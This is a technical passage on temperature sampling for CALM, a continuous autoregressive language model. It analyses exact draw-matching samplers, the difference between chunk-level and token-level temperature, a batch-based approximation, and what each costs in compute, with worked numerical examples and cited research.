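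The algorithm needs few draws when the model is confident. If one chunk has a probability of 0.9, the algorithm needs an average of at most 2.5 draws at T = 0.5 and 4.2 at T = 1/3, regardless of how the remaining 0.1 is divided among the other chunks.

Real text lies between these cases. A published score allows a rough estimate, which is again not from the paper. A small CALM model scored 1.25 out of 100 on four-token sequences with the Brier estimator. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the expected Brier score equals the collision rate, so two draws would be identical about 1.25% of the time. At T = 0.5, the expected number of draws per chunk is 2 divided by the collision rate, or 160. The actual average would be higher because the collision rate varies by context, and contexts where matches are rare add far more draws than are removed where matches are common.

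All draws for one chunk share the same hidden state, so the program runs the large Transformer once and repeats only the generative head and the decoder. It can also run many draws in parallel. If it makes the draws one at a time instead, it can end each attempt at the first mismatch, which reduces the 300 million draws at T = 1/3 to about 200 million. The number of draws varies widely, however. When matches are rare, about one output in twenty needs more than three times the average number.

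There are exact methods for T = 1/n other than matching n draws. *From the Bernoulli Factory to a Dice Enterprise via Perfect Sampling* (Morina, Łatuszyński and colleagues, 2019) extends Bernoulli factories from coins to dice with many faces. One of its examples uses a coin that lands heads with probability p to choose among three outcomes with probabilities proportional to p^20, p^10(1−p)^10 and (1−p)^20. With a fair coin, waiting for 20 tosses to match the required pattern takes about a million attempts.

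Morina and colleagues instead built a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among a set of states, whose long-run distribution is the desired one. They ran it using coupling from the past, which starts a copy of the chain in every state and updates all the copies with the same tosses until they reach the same state. For a coin, they could always add states to make the average number of tosses grow only linearly with the degree of the polynomials. For dice, they describe the running times as acceptable if the degree and the number of faces are not too large. The chain needs at least one state for every outcome, so the method is ruled out for CALM, where every possible four-token chunk is an outcome.

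### The jump just below T = 1

Sampling at T = 1 takes one draw. At T = 0.99, the tempered distribution is almost the same, but sampling from it takes an average of 10,001 draws when there are 10,000 equally likely chunks. As T approaches 1 from below, the average number of draws approaches one more than the number of chunks the model can produce. With four-token chunks, that number can exceed a billion billion.

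The second stage causes the jump. Just below T = 1, the first stage takes a single draw as its candidate, and α is close to zero, so mismatches almost never end the attempt. The program then keeps drawing until the candidate comes up again, which takes about 1/P(x) draws. A candidate with a probability of one in a million appears once in a million attempts, but it then takes a million draws to come up again, so it adds one draw to the average. Every possible chunk adds one draw in the same way, however unlikely it is.

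A long tail of unlikely chunks can therefore make a mild reduction in temperature take far more draws than a strong one. Suppose one chunk has a probability of 0.9 and a million others share the remaining 0.1 equally. By the formula above, T = 0.5 takes about 2.5 draws on average and T = 0.8 about 20,000. At T = 0.5 the program rejects a tail chunk as soon as the second draw differs, but at T = 0.8 a tail chunk becomes the candidate in one attempt out of ten and then requires about 178,000 redraws on average.

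For this reason, Shao and colleagues advise against temperatures near 1. This rules out much of the range people normally use, since the defaults La Rosa found for ordinary models run from 0.6 to 1.0.

A different second stage would not reduce the expected number of draws. Mendo proved that, as p approaches zero, this number grows at least as fast for any competing method as for Mendo's, provided that the competing method's probability of needing more than n draws falls exponentially with n. A short argument that is not in the CALM paper gives a stronger result. Any factory for p^α that works for every p can accept only after at least one match. If it sometimes accepted without one, it would still do so when p is almost zero, but p^α is then almost zero too. The expected number of matches is thus at least the probability of acceptance, p^α. Since each draw matches with probability p, the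 expected number of draws is at least p^α / p = p^(α−1), which is the number Mendo's method uses.

The argument fails if the developer knows a lower limit for the probability of every possible chunk, because a factory could then accept most candidates immediately when α is small. CALM does not provide such a limit.

### Temperatures above 1

The algorithm only sharpens the distribution. To flatten it by the same approach, the program would draw a chunk from the model and accept it with a probability that makes the output proportional to P(x)^(1/T). That acceptance probability is

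c × P(x)^(1/T − 1)

where c is a constant. Above T = 1 the exponent is negative, so the rarer a chunk is, the more readily the program has to accept it. Acceptance probabilities cannot exceed 1, so c must be small enough for the rarest chunk. Without knowing the smallest chunk probability, a developer has no safe value for c.

For A, B and C at T = 2, the largest possible c is √0.2, or 0.447. The program would then accept C always, B 82% of the time and A 63% of the time. If the model could also produce a chunk with a probability of one in a billion, c would have to fall to about 0.00003, and the program would accept a chunk whose probability is 0.5 once in 22,000 attempts.

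The program also can't compute the acceptance probability, because P(x) is unknown, so it needs another Bernoulli factory. If a lower limit for P(x) is known and c is slightly below its maximum, the function satisfies the conditions under which Nacu and Peres proved that a fast factory exists. Even so, such factories can take a lot of computation.

Flegal and Herbei (2012), in *Exact sampling for intractable probability distributions via a Bernoulli factory*, faced a similar problem in statistics. They had to accept proposals with a probability they could sample but not calculate, sometimes multiplied by a factor above 1. To double an unknown probability between 0 and 0.4, earlier methods needed at least 65,536 draws per result. Flegal and Herbei reduced this to 256.

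A different design works at temperatures above 1 without any lower limit. The program picks a candidate uniformly from a list of all possible chunks, rather than from the model, and then uses draws from the model to accept it with probability P(x)^(1/T). The exponent is between 0 and 1 when T is above 1, so Mendo's factory applies directly. Paes Leme and Niazadeh call this pattern, a uniform proposal followed by a factory that accepts it or restarts, a Bernoulli race.

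By a calculation not taken from these papers, the race needs about 3.2 draws on average for A, B and C at T = 2. In general, the average is at least the number of chunks on the list, so for four-token chunks it is again more than a billion billion. If the list contains even one chunk that the model can never produce, the program still finishes eventually, but the expected number of draws is infinite.

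Faster replacements for a Bernoulli race exist in some other problems. One is choosing a random one-to-one matching between two groups of n items with prescribed probabilities. An earlier race for this problem needed at least n^(2n−1) coin flips on average in a simple case, or 10^19 for n = 10. Paes Leme and Niazadeh found a method in which the average number of flips grows only polynomially with n and with the inverse of the smallest probability. Their method relies on the output having to reproduce the given probabilities themselves, which sample averages estimate without bias. Tempering requires powers of the probabilities, so the method does not apply directly.

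Exact sampling above T = 1 is therefore possible in theory, but neither approach is practical for CALM. A developer who wants more varied text has to use something other than exact temperature sampling.

### What "provably exact" depends on

Shao and colleagues call their algorithm "provably exact", in contrast to methods that adjust a model's internal noise and change the output distribution in ways that are hard to calculate. The proof is correct but relies on several conditions.

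The draws must be independent, which they are in CALM if the program generates a new noise vector for each one. A programming error could easily make all the draws in an attempt use the same noise vector. They would then decode to the same chunk, the first attempt would always succeed, and the text would come out at T = 1 whatever temperature the user had set. The only sign of the error in the output would be that the text was more varied than it should be.

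The algorithm also needs discrete outputs. Two vectors sampled from CALM would almost never match exactly, so the algorithm has to compare the decoded chunks. A model that outputs speech or images directly from continuous vectors has no such decoding step, so the algorithm cannot be applied to it without defining which outputs count as equal.

The result is exact only relative to the model's own distribution over chunks. If the model gives a wrong chunk a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, then T = 0.5 changes their ratio from 4:3 to 16:9, so the mistake becomes more common. Ordinary temperature sharpens a model's errors in the same way. The output also generally differs from what an ordinary token-by-token model would write at the same temperature, because applying temperature to whole chunks is not equivalent to applying it to each token.

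The program has to run until it accepts a chunk. A product that must respond within a fixed time needs a limit on the number of draws and a rule for what to output at that limit, and the proof does not cover that case. Suppose the program makes one attempt at T = 0.5 with A, B and C and, if the two draws differ, outputs a fresh draw instead. It then outputs A with probability 0.25 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.56, which is closer to the original 0.5 than to the correct 0.658. With 10,000 equally likely chunks and a limit of 1,000 draws, the program would reach the limit without a match about 95% of the time. To keep the number of draws fixed, Shao and colleagues also propose an approximate method that looks for matches within a single large batch.

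## Temperature applied to a whole chunk and to each token

The matching algorithm applies temperature to the probability of a whole chunk (chunk temperature), while an ordinary model applies it to each token in turn (token temperature). Both methods raise probabilities to the power 1/T. But even if two models give every chunk the same probability at T = 1, the same change in T can make a chunk more likely under one method and less likely under the other.

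### A two-token example

Suppose a chunk has two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the second token is equally likely to be any of ten tokens, while after *b* only one is possible. Ten possible chunks therefore start with *a*, each with probability 0.06, and one starts with *b*, with probability 0.4.

Token temperature at T = 0.5 squares 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing 0.36 by their sum gives a probability of 0.69 for *a*. Chunk temperature squares the probabilities of the eleven chunks instead. The ten that start with *a* get 0.0036 each, or 0.036 together, and the one that starts with *b* gets 0.16. The probability of *a* is then 0.036 / 0.196, or 0.18.

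Counting matching draws shows why. Of 1,000 pairs of draws, on average 360 both start with *a* and 160 both start with *b*. Only 36 of the 360 pairs that start with *a* also agree on the second token, while all 160 that start with *b* do. The program accepts only complete matches, so it accepts *b* 160 times and *a* 36 times. To apply temperature to each token, the program would keep the first token once two draws agreed on it, then redraw only the second token until two draws matched there too. It would then keep all 360 matches on *a* and all 160 on *b*, so *a* would be the more common first token.

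In the formula for token temperature, this second chance appears as an extra division:

P_token(x₁x₂) = P(x₁)^(1/T) × P(x₂ | x₁)^(1/T) / (Z × Z(x₁))

Z is the sum of the first tokens' probabilities, each raised to the same power, and Z(x₁) is the same sum for the tokens that can follow x₁. Here Z(a) is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and Z(b) is 1. Per-token temperature divides by Z(x₁), which multiplies the weight of every chunk that starts with *a* by ten. Chunk temperature gives no such boost because it divides all chunks by the same constant. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of the step-by-step sums is the same for every possible sequence. In this example, they would agree if *b* also had ten equally likely continuations.

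### How later tokens affect the choice of the first

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the exact relation between the two temperatures. They worked with whole answers, but the same algebra holds for a chunk. Under chunk temperature, the weight of a first token v is

P(v)^(1/T) × C(v), where C(v) = Σ P(rest | v)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every way to complete the chunk after v. The first factor is ordinary token temperature. The second factor measures how concentrated the continuations are, and at T = 0.5 it is their collision rate. In the example, C(a) is 0.1 and C(b) is 1, which reverses the preference for *a*. Chunk temperature therefore favors a token that leads to one likely continuation over a token that leads to many unlikely ones.

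Above T = 1, the second factor favors tokens with many continuations. At T = 2, token temperature lowers the probability of *a* to 0.55, while chunk temperature raises it to 0.79.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that for any T below 1, there are distributions over two-token texts for which token temperature and chunk temperature almost never produce the same text. In one example of the proof's construction, one possible first token has a probability of 1/11 and a single continuation, while the other has a probability of 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely continuations. At T = 0.5, token temperature picks the less likely token 1% of the time, and chunk temperature picks it 99% of the time.

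So no formula converts one kind of temperature into the other. In the example with *a* and *b*, every token temperature below 1 raises the probability of *a* above 0.6, and every chunk temperature below 1 lowers it.

### The same T at different chunk lengths

At K = 1, a chunk is a single token and the two temperatures are identical. The difference can grow quickly with K. Suppose *a* still has a probability of 0.6, and each token after it has two equally likely options, while the text after *b* is fixed. The table shows how often chunk temperature would pick *a*. These figures are calculations, not published results, as are those in this section's other worked examples unless a source is named.

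| Temperature | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 22% | 1.7% |
| 1/3 | 77% | 5% | 0.02% |

A temperature chosen for one CALM model could therefore produce much more or much less varied text in another with a different chunk length, even if both had learned the same distribution.

The effect of temperature also depends on a token's position in its chunk, because the token's weight depends on the tokens after it in the same chunk. With K = 4, the fourth token has none after it, so it gets ordinary token temperature. At T = 0.5, the model picks *a* over *b* with probability 0.69 if the choice falls on the fourth token, but 0.18 if it falls on the third, where the next token is in the same chunk. Adding one word near the start of a text could therefore shift the chunk boundaries and change the probability, even if the word is irrelevant to the choice.

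Temperature settings tuned on ordinary models therefore do not transfer to CALM. If a token temperature of 0.6 works well for a chatbot, a chunk temperature of 0.6 may not work as well in CALM, even with an exact sampler. Shao and colleagues did find CALM settings that matched a Transformer's average accuracy and diversity, but models with the same averages can still produce different text.

A program could apply token temperature to CALM exactly by matching draws one position at a time, as described above. After accepting the first token, it would keep only draws that start with that token, then match those on the second token, and so on. In the two-token example at T = 0.5, this takes about 28 draws on average, compared with about 10 for chunk temperature. Longer chunks take more draws. If the first three tokens have a combined probability of 0.001, the program needs a thousand draws on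 average to get one it can use for the fourth.

### What whole-sequence temperature did in ordinary models

Research on ordinary models has mostly applied temperature to entire answers rather than to chunks. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) called token temperature "myopic" and illustrated the problem with a model that has to choose a command. The model gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant answers share the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature should remove the irrelevant answers and leave the three commands equally likely. But two of the commands start with "tap", so lowering the token temperature favors that word, and the probability of "close door" approaches zero as the temperature does.

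Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on text weighted by P(x)^(1/T − 1). Since text x already occurs with probability P(x), its total weight becomes P(x)^(1/T), as required. The probabilities of long texts vary too much for stable training, so for GPT-2 they based the weight on only the next eight tokens. This window is similar to a chunk of eight tokens, but it moves forward one token at a time.

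The new method gave the medium and large GPT-2 models a better balance between producing likely text and avoiding repetition than token temperature did. On analogy questions where three of the four options shared a first word, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 31.7% for the large model but fell from 27.5% to 23.0% for the small one. The large model's text became less similar to human writing. Its MAUVE score was 0.76 without temperature, 0.57 with token temperature 0.8, and 0.41 with the new method at 0.9.

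Interest grew after Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied the idea to mathematics, programming and science questions without fine-tuning. They sampled from the tempered distribution of complete answers, which they call the power distribution. Their program drafts part of an answer, picks a random position in it, and rewrites everything after that position. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that compares the two versions' probabilities. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, as the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

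| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Token temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Whole-answer temperature 0.25 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Whole-answer temperature came close to matching reinforcement learning and raised the MATH500 score by 25 points, but token temperature alone accounted for 19 of them. The other six required generating about nine times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the extra computation could explain such gains by comparing an improved version of the sampler with a simpler method that used the same number of tokens. The simpler method generated several answers at low token temperature and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The improved sampler did better in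 five of six comparisons. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a sampler that runs 7 to 40 times as fast as Karan and Du's.

Power sampling does not always beat token temperature. Ji and colleagues found that token temperature scored 43.0% on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, compared with 36.4% for their own power sampler and 34.5% for Karan and Du's. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that Karan and Du's method did not clearly beat greedy decoding on competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. Compared with ordinary sampling, the method raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. A likely reason is that repetition reinforces itself, as Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, so a looping answer can have a high total probability.

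Whole-answer temperature reduced diversity less than reinforcement learning did. Karan and Du gave the model several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. With many attempts, whole-answer temperature solved as many problems as plain sampling, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer. Ji and colleagues measured repetition by generating eight answers to each of 100 problems. The rate of duplicate answers was 58.3% with token temperature, 62.5% with their power sampler and 83.3% after reinforcement learning.

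These results provide little evidence about chunks of four tokens. Karan and Du's answers to MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, so their sampler could weigh an early decision by its effect on hundreds of later ones. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain. Zhou and colleagues give the choice of a proof strategy as an example of such a decision. The next three tokens would rarely show whether the strategy works, so chunk temperature in CALM could rarely favor the better strategy on that basis. CALM also cannot use these samplers, because they need the probability of each answer.

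### Which temperature suits which goal

Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, asked which decoding method is best if the model's token probabilities are correct. Plain sampling at T = 1 is always optimal for imitating the distribution of human text. A method for finding the single best answer is optimal only if it never outputs a worse one, which rules out random sampling except in special cases. A token temperature between 0 and 1 is optimal for neither goal unless the distribution is uniform or gives one option all the probability. The same reasoning applies to chunk temperature because it also distorts the distribution and samples at random.

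As T approaches zero, sampling becomes deterministic with both temperatures. Token temperature becomes greedy decoding, which in the two-token example picks *a* and produces a chunk with probability 0.06. Chunk temperature picks the most probable chunk, *b* and its continuation, which has probability 0.4. However, always taking the best chunk may not produce the best text. Trauger and Tewari proved that for any two lookahead lengths shorter than the full text, there are distributions on which the shorter finds the best answer and the longer does not. They also proved that no fast method succeeds on every distribution.

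People lower the temperature because a model's probabilities are inaccurate, especially for unlikely tokens. The choice between chunk and token temperature depends on whether different strings count as different answers. Chunk temperature treats each string as a separate answer, which suits commands or code, where "tap door" and "close door" do different things. It never changes which of two chunks is more probable, but token temperature can. But in ordinary prose, many strings mean the same thing, and chunk temperature penalizes an idea for having several good wordings.

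Suppose the ten chunks that start with *a* are ten ways to phrase a correct answer, and the chunk that starts with *b* is wrong. At T = 0.5, chunk temperature lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 18%, while token temperature raises it to 69%. If the ten chunks are instead ten different mistakes and *b* is correct, chunk temperature raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 82%, and token temperature lowers it to 31%. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a developer has to test both methods on the intended task to choose between them.

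## Approximating low temperature by comparing a batch of draws

The exact algorithm throws away every draw from a failed attempt, so it can need thousands of draws for one chunk. For low temperatures, Shao and colleagues also propose a method that makes a fixed number of draws, the batch size N, and compares all of them with one another. Splitting a hundred draws into separate pairs gives only 50 comparisons, while comparing every draw with every other gives 4,950, so matches are much easier to find. The tradeoff is that the output only approximates the tempered distribution.

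### Counting matches in a batch

The method works only for temperatures of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on (T = 1/n, where n is a whole number above 1).

1. Draw N chunks and count how often each different chunk appears.
2. Give every chunk that appears at least n times a weight equal to the number of ways to choose n of its copies. For n = 2, a chunk with c copies has weight c(c − 1)/2.
3. If no chunk appears n times, lower n by one and repeat step 2.
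4. Pick one of the weighted chunks at random, in proportion to the weights, and output it.

Shao and colleagues illustrate this with ten draws at T = 0.5, in which A appears three times, B appears twice and five other chunks appear once each. The three copies of A form three pairs, and the two copies of B form one. The program therefore outputs A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

The biased method, squaring the frequencies, would give A and B weights of 9 and 4 and each of the other five chunks a weight of 1, so A would be chosen only half the time. Counting pairs of different draws removes the bias, because no draw is matched with itself. A chunk with probability 0.2 forms on average 1.8 of the 45 pairs in ten draws, which is exactly 0.2² of them. *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy* (Skórski, 2026) uses the same count to estimate the probability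 that n draws are all the same, and notes that this estimate is unbiased for every n.

### Why a finite batch sharpens too little

Each weight is correct on average, but the output probability is one weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose we take three draws from the earlier example, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (Worked examples without a cited source are calculations, not published results.) The batch AAA contains three matching pairs and the batch AAB contains one. To reproduce T = 0.5 exactly, AAA would have to count three times as much as AAB, but each batch produces one output, so batches full of a likely chunk have too little influence.

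Step 3 weakens the sharpening further. In 18% of batches the three draws all differ, and the program outputs one of them at random. Overall it outputs A with probability 0.56, compared with 0.658 under the exact distribution. If the program drew a new batch instead of lowering n, it would output A with probability 0.61, so step 3 accounts for about half of the error.

| Batch size N | Probability of A at T = 0.5 |
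|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| Exact | 0.658 |

A batch of two draws gives the same output distribution as a single draw. If the two draws match, the program outputs their common value, and if they differ, it picks one at random, so the procedure is equivalent to always picking one of the two at random.

Shao and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as N grows. Each chunk's share of the batch approaches its true probability P(x), so its share of the total weight approaches P(x)^n / Σ P(u)^n. Because the share of the total weight always lies between 0 and 1, its average converges to the same value.

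Their proof does not give a rate, but Skórski's results indicate the scale. The number of draws needed to estimate Σ P(x)^n reliably is proportional to that sum raised to the power −1/n. For 10,000 equally likely chunks, this is 100 draws at T = 1/2 and about 460 at T = 1/3, times a factor that depends on the accuracy required. The exact algorithm needs 20,000 draws at T = 1/2 and 300 million at T = 1/3. Skórski also proves that, in the worst case, no other way of using the samples can reduce the number needed for the estimate by more than a constant factor.

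The restriction to T = 1/n also has a statistical basis. In *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions*, Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues (2014) showed how many samples are needed to estimate a sum of powers of the probabilities of k possible outcomes. A whole-number power n above 1 needs about k^(1−1/n) samples, while a fractional power above 1 needs nearly k. With 10,000 possible chunks, the sum for T = 0.5 needs about a hundred draws in the worst case, and the sum for T = 0.4 needs thousands. Powers below 1, which correspond to temperatures above 1, need even more. At T = 2, the sum needs roughly k², or 100 million draws. These figures are for estimating the sum rather than drawing one chunk, but they suggest that a batch method for other temperatures would need many draws.

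### When nothing repeats

Shao and colleagues describe a batch without n copies of any chunk as a rare case, which is true when the model is confident but not when many chunks are equally likely. With 10,000 equally likely chunks and N = 100, about 61% of batches contain no repeat. At T = 1/2, the program handles these batches by lowering n from 2 to 1 and outputting an ordinary draw, as if the temperature were 1.

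This does no harm when the chunks are equally likely, but it matters when one chunk stands out from a long tail. Suppose the favorite has a probability of 1% and 9,900 others have a probability of 0.01% each. Exact tempering squares these probabilities and renormalizes them, so the favorite goes from 100 times as likely as each other chunk to 10,000 times as likely, and is output about half the time. The table shows about how often the batch method would output it.

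| Batch size N | T = 1/2 | T = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 22% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 97% |
| Exact | 50% | 99% |

With N = 100, the favorite appears once per batch on average, and 74% of batches contain it at most once. In those batches the favorite cannot form a pair, so the program nearly always outputs a tail chunk. Lowering the temperature from 1/2 to 1/3 hardly helps, because few batches contain three copies of any chunk and the program usually lowers n again.

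The method is much more accurate when the model is confident. With A, B and C at T = 1/3 and N = 100, it outputs A about 77% of the time, close to the exact 78%. An exact sampler would need a temperature of about 0.35 to produce that 77%, and about 0.58 to produce the 23% in the long-tail example. So the same settings act like quite different temperatures in the two contexts, and they sharpen the distribution least where the model is least certain.

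This pattern is unfortunate because developers lower the temperature partly to avoid the unreliable tail, which is likely to carry the most probability in uncertain contexts. When a batch does contain matches, the program excludes every chunk with fewer than n copies, whereas exact temperature sampling does not truncate the distribution.

### Accuracy and diversity in CALM

To test the method, Shao and colleagues split the Brier estimator into two measures. The first, accuracy, is the probability that one output matches the true text. The second is the collision rate of the batch method's outputs, which rises as they become less diverse. They averaged both measures over sequences of one to four tokens, as for BrierLM.

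In one experiment, Shao and colleagues held the temperature T at 1/3 and varied the batch size N from 1 to 1,000. In another, they held N at 500 and lowered T from 1/2 to 1/6. Raising N and lowering T both increased accuracy and reduced diversity, but changing N covered a much wider range. They conclude that N is the more effective control, because lowering the temperature can only use the information in a finite batch.

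The long-tail example shows how this happens. At N = 100, too few chunks repeat for a lower temperature to make much difference. But part of the contrast comes from the ranges the experiments cover. The first starts at N = 1, which is plain sampling with no sharpening, while the second starts at T = 1/2 with 500 draws, where the output is already sharp. If the second had included T = 1, it would also have started from plain sampling.

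Shao and colleagues then compared CALM with a Transformer that had nearly the same BrierLM score. They varied the Transformer's softmax temperature from 1 to 0.4 and CALM's batch size from 1 to 1,000, again with T at 1/3. The two models had almost the same curve of accuracy against collision rate. A batch size of about 100 matched a softmax temperature of 0.6, and 200 matched 0.5.

This result makes the method more useful than its list of permitted temperatures suggests, since a developer can reach intermediate settings by changing N. In most sampling methods, more samples bring the output closer to a fixed target. Here, changing N also changes the effective temperature. The nominal temperature was 1/3 throughout, but the finite-batch error raised the effective temperature to roughly 0.6 or 0.5. A developer who raises N to improve the approximation will therefore also get less varied text.

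The two models can match on average and still behave differently in individual contexts. A softmax temperature of 0.6 raises token probabilities to the same power in every context, while a CALM batch of 100 may sharpen the distribution more where the model is confident and less where it is uncertain. These differences can cancel in an average over many contexts. Grouping contexts by the model's uncertainty would reveal them, but Shao and colleagues did not publish such a comparison.

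The averages also barely reflect rare mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's chunks come from a tail of thousands of bad ones. Removing the tail would produce relative increases of about 1% in accuracy and 2% in the collision rate, too small to notice on a plotted curve. Yet a 500-token text contains 125 chunks, and 72% of such texts would include at least one bad chunk.

Both measures only compare sequences of up to four tokens, so they cannot detect a text that loops or contradicts itself over several sentences. They also require exact matches, so two wordings of the same idea count as diverse, and a correct paraphrase of the true text counts as wrong.

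### What a batch costs

As in the exact algorithm, each extra draw reruns only the generative head and the decoder. The head has about 10% of the model's parameters, so by a simple estimate, N = 100 draws take about 11 times as much computation as a single draw (0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.9).

This figure is too low because it ignores the decoder. At each of the four token positions, the decoder multiplies a hidden state of 512 numbers by the embeddings of about 128,000 tokens, the vocabulary of CALM's Llama 3 tokenizer. This takes about 1.3 × 10^8 operations per token of text, nearly half of CALM-M's total for an ordinary draw. The table adds the operations of the head and the decoder for each model. Its first column of figures comes from the CALM paper, and the rest are estimates based on the published layer sizes.

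| Model | One draw, FLOPs per token (×10^8) | Each further draw (×10^8) | Total at N = 100, relative to one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-M | 2.9 | 1.4 | 50 times |
| CALM-L | 4.6 | 1.6 | 35 times |
| CALM-XL | 9.4 | 2.1 | 23 times |

CALM saves only enough computation for very few extra draws. CALM-M uses 1.5 × 10^8 fewer operations per token than Transformer-S, about as many as one more draw takes. By interpolation between the published scores, a Transformer as good as CALM-XL would use about 13.3 × 10^8 operations per token, so CALM-XL could make one extra draw, but not quite two, before using more than that. A batch of two has no effect on the output, so any batch large enough to sharpen the text takes more computation than an ordinary model of the same quality, which can apply temperature with almost no extra computation. At N = 100, CALM-XL would need about 16 times as much computation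 as the equally good Transformer.

The user's delay could be much smaller than these ratios suggest, because a graphics processor (GPU) can run the draws in parallel. When a GPU generates text for a single user, it often spends more time reading the model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic, and all the draws can share one reading of the weights. On a busy server, which has less idle capacity, the extra draws would take computation away from other users. Shao and colleagues measured cost in operations and did not publish timings.

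The program could avoid some decoding by starting with only the first token of every draw. If a draw's first token is unique, the draw cannot match another, so the program could skip the rest of it. It would need to decode that draw fully only if it became the output.

Using a decoder that needs less compute is riskier. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) replaced the decoders of several continuous models with simple linear maps. For ELF, a model that generates text by gradually removing noise from vectors, the map chose the same token as the original decoder 97.17% of the time. At that rate, about one four-token chunk in nine would contain a different token, which could hide real matches. For CALM, they found a large gap between the map's performance on vectors supplied to it and its performance on vectors the model generated, and sampling depends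 only on the generated vectors.

### Finding the most probable chunk

The batch method can also approximate greedy decoding, the zero-temperature limit in which chunk temperature always selects the most probable chunk. If n is at least as large as the batch, the program lowers n until it equals the highest count of any chunk, then outputs the chunk with that count, breaking ties at random. The most frequent chunk in the batch may not be the most probable one under the model.

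Suppose the two most likely chunks have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25. After N draws, the first leads by 0.05N on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.74√N. The first chunk has a 95% probability of being ahead when its average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 590 draws. The required number of draws grows with the inverse square of the gap, so separating 0.30 from 0.29 would take about 16,000. An ordinary model computes both probabilities in one pass and can rank them however close they are.

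The figure of 590 assumes that the developer knows the size of the gap in advance. Otherwise the program has to decide from the draws when to stop. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem, building on *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries* (Shah, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019). It cites the earlier paper's lower bound on the average number of draws needed by any stopping rule that is reliable on every distribution. For 0.30 against 0.25 at 95% confidence, the bound is about 930 draws.

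Jain and colleagues' rule compares only the two most frequent outcomes and stops when their counts are far enough apart. The required margin increases with the number of outcomes that could be the most probable. If the program allows for all 2^60 four-token chunks from a vocabulary of 32,768, the rule needs more than 20,000 draws to distinguish an outcome with probability 0.30 from one with probability 0.25. The rule approaches the lower bound only as the permitted chance of error goes to zero.

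Most of this computation is needed because the program cannot calculate probabilities. If it could calculate the probability of each chunk it had drawn, it would need to draw the most likely one only once. Nine draws include a chunk with probability 0.30 at least 95% of the time. Even then, the program could not be certain it had found the most likely chunk without ruling out those it had not drawn. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026) points out that one unseen outcome may hold all the remaining probability and so be the most likely of all. With CALM, the program cannot calculate how much probability remains.

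In many applications, the developer does not need the single most probable chunk. Choosing a chunk with probability 0.25 over one with 0.30 may do no harm, and Jain and colleagues note that their method can accept any outcome within a chosen distance of the best. The most probable chunk is also easier to identify when it is far more probable than any other. In the long-tail example, the most frequent chunk in 1,000 draws is almost always the one with probability 1%, because it appears about ten times and hardly any other chunk appears more than three times.

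### Repeatable output from a fixed seed

Developers also use greedy decoding to remove random variation between runs. CALM can do this with a single draw per chunk, without finding the most probable chunk.

A computer normally generates random numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the developer fixes the seed, CALM receives the same noise vectors in every run, so the same prompt produces the same text. This also works with the batch method if the program makes the random choice in step 4 repeatable too. The draws within a batch still need different noise vectors, as in the exact algorithm.

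Text from a fixed seed is still an ordinary random sample. In the example with A, B and C, one seed in five would produce C. CALM would then output C on every run with that seed, so repeating the run would not reveal that A is more than twice as likely. Fixed seeds are useful for debugging and reproducing a reported problem, but a developer who wants to know how often a model makes some mistake has to try many seeds.

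A seed that produces a likely chunk after one prompt may produce an unlikely one after another, because the head combines the seed's noise with the hidden state. Retraining can have the same effect, so two versions of a model tested with one seed may give different results because of that draw, even if the new version is no better or worse on average.

Neither greedy decoding nor a fixed seed guarantees identical text on real hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. But a server running a deployed model processes requests from several users together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)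 explains that the number of requests affects how the GPU divides its sums, and therefore the order of the additions.

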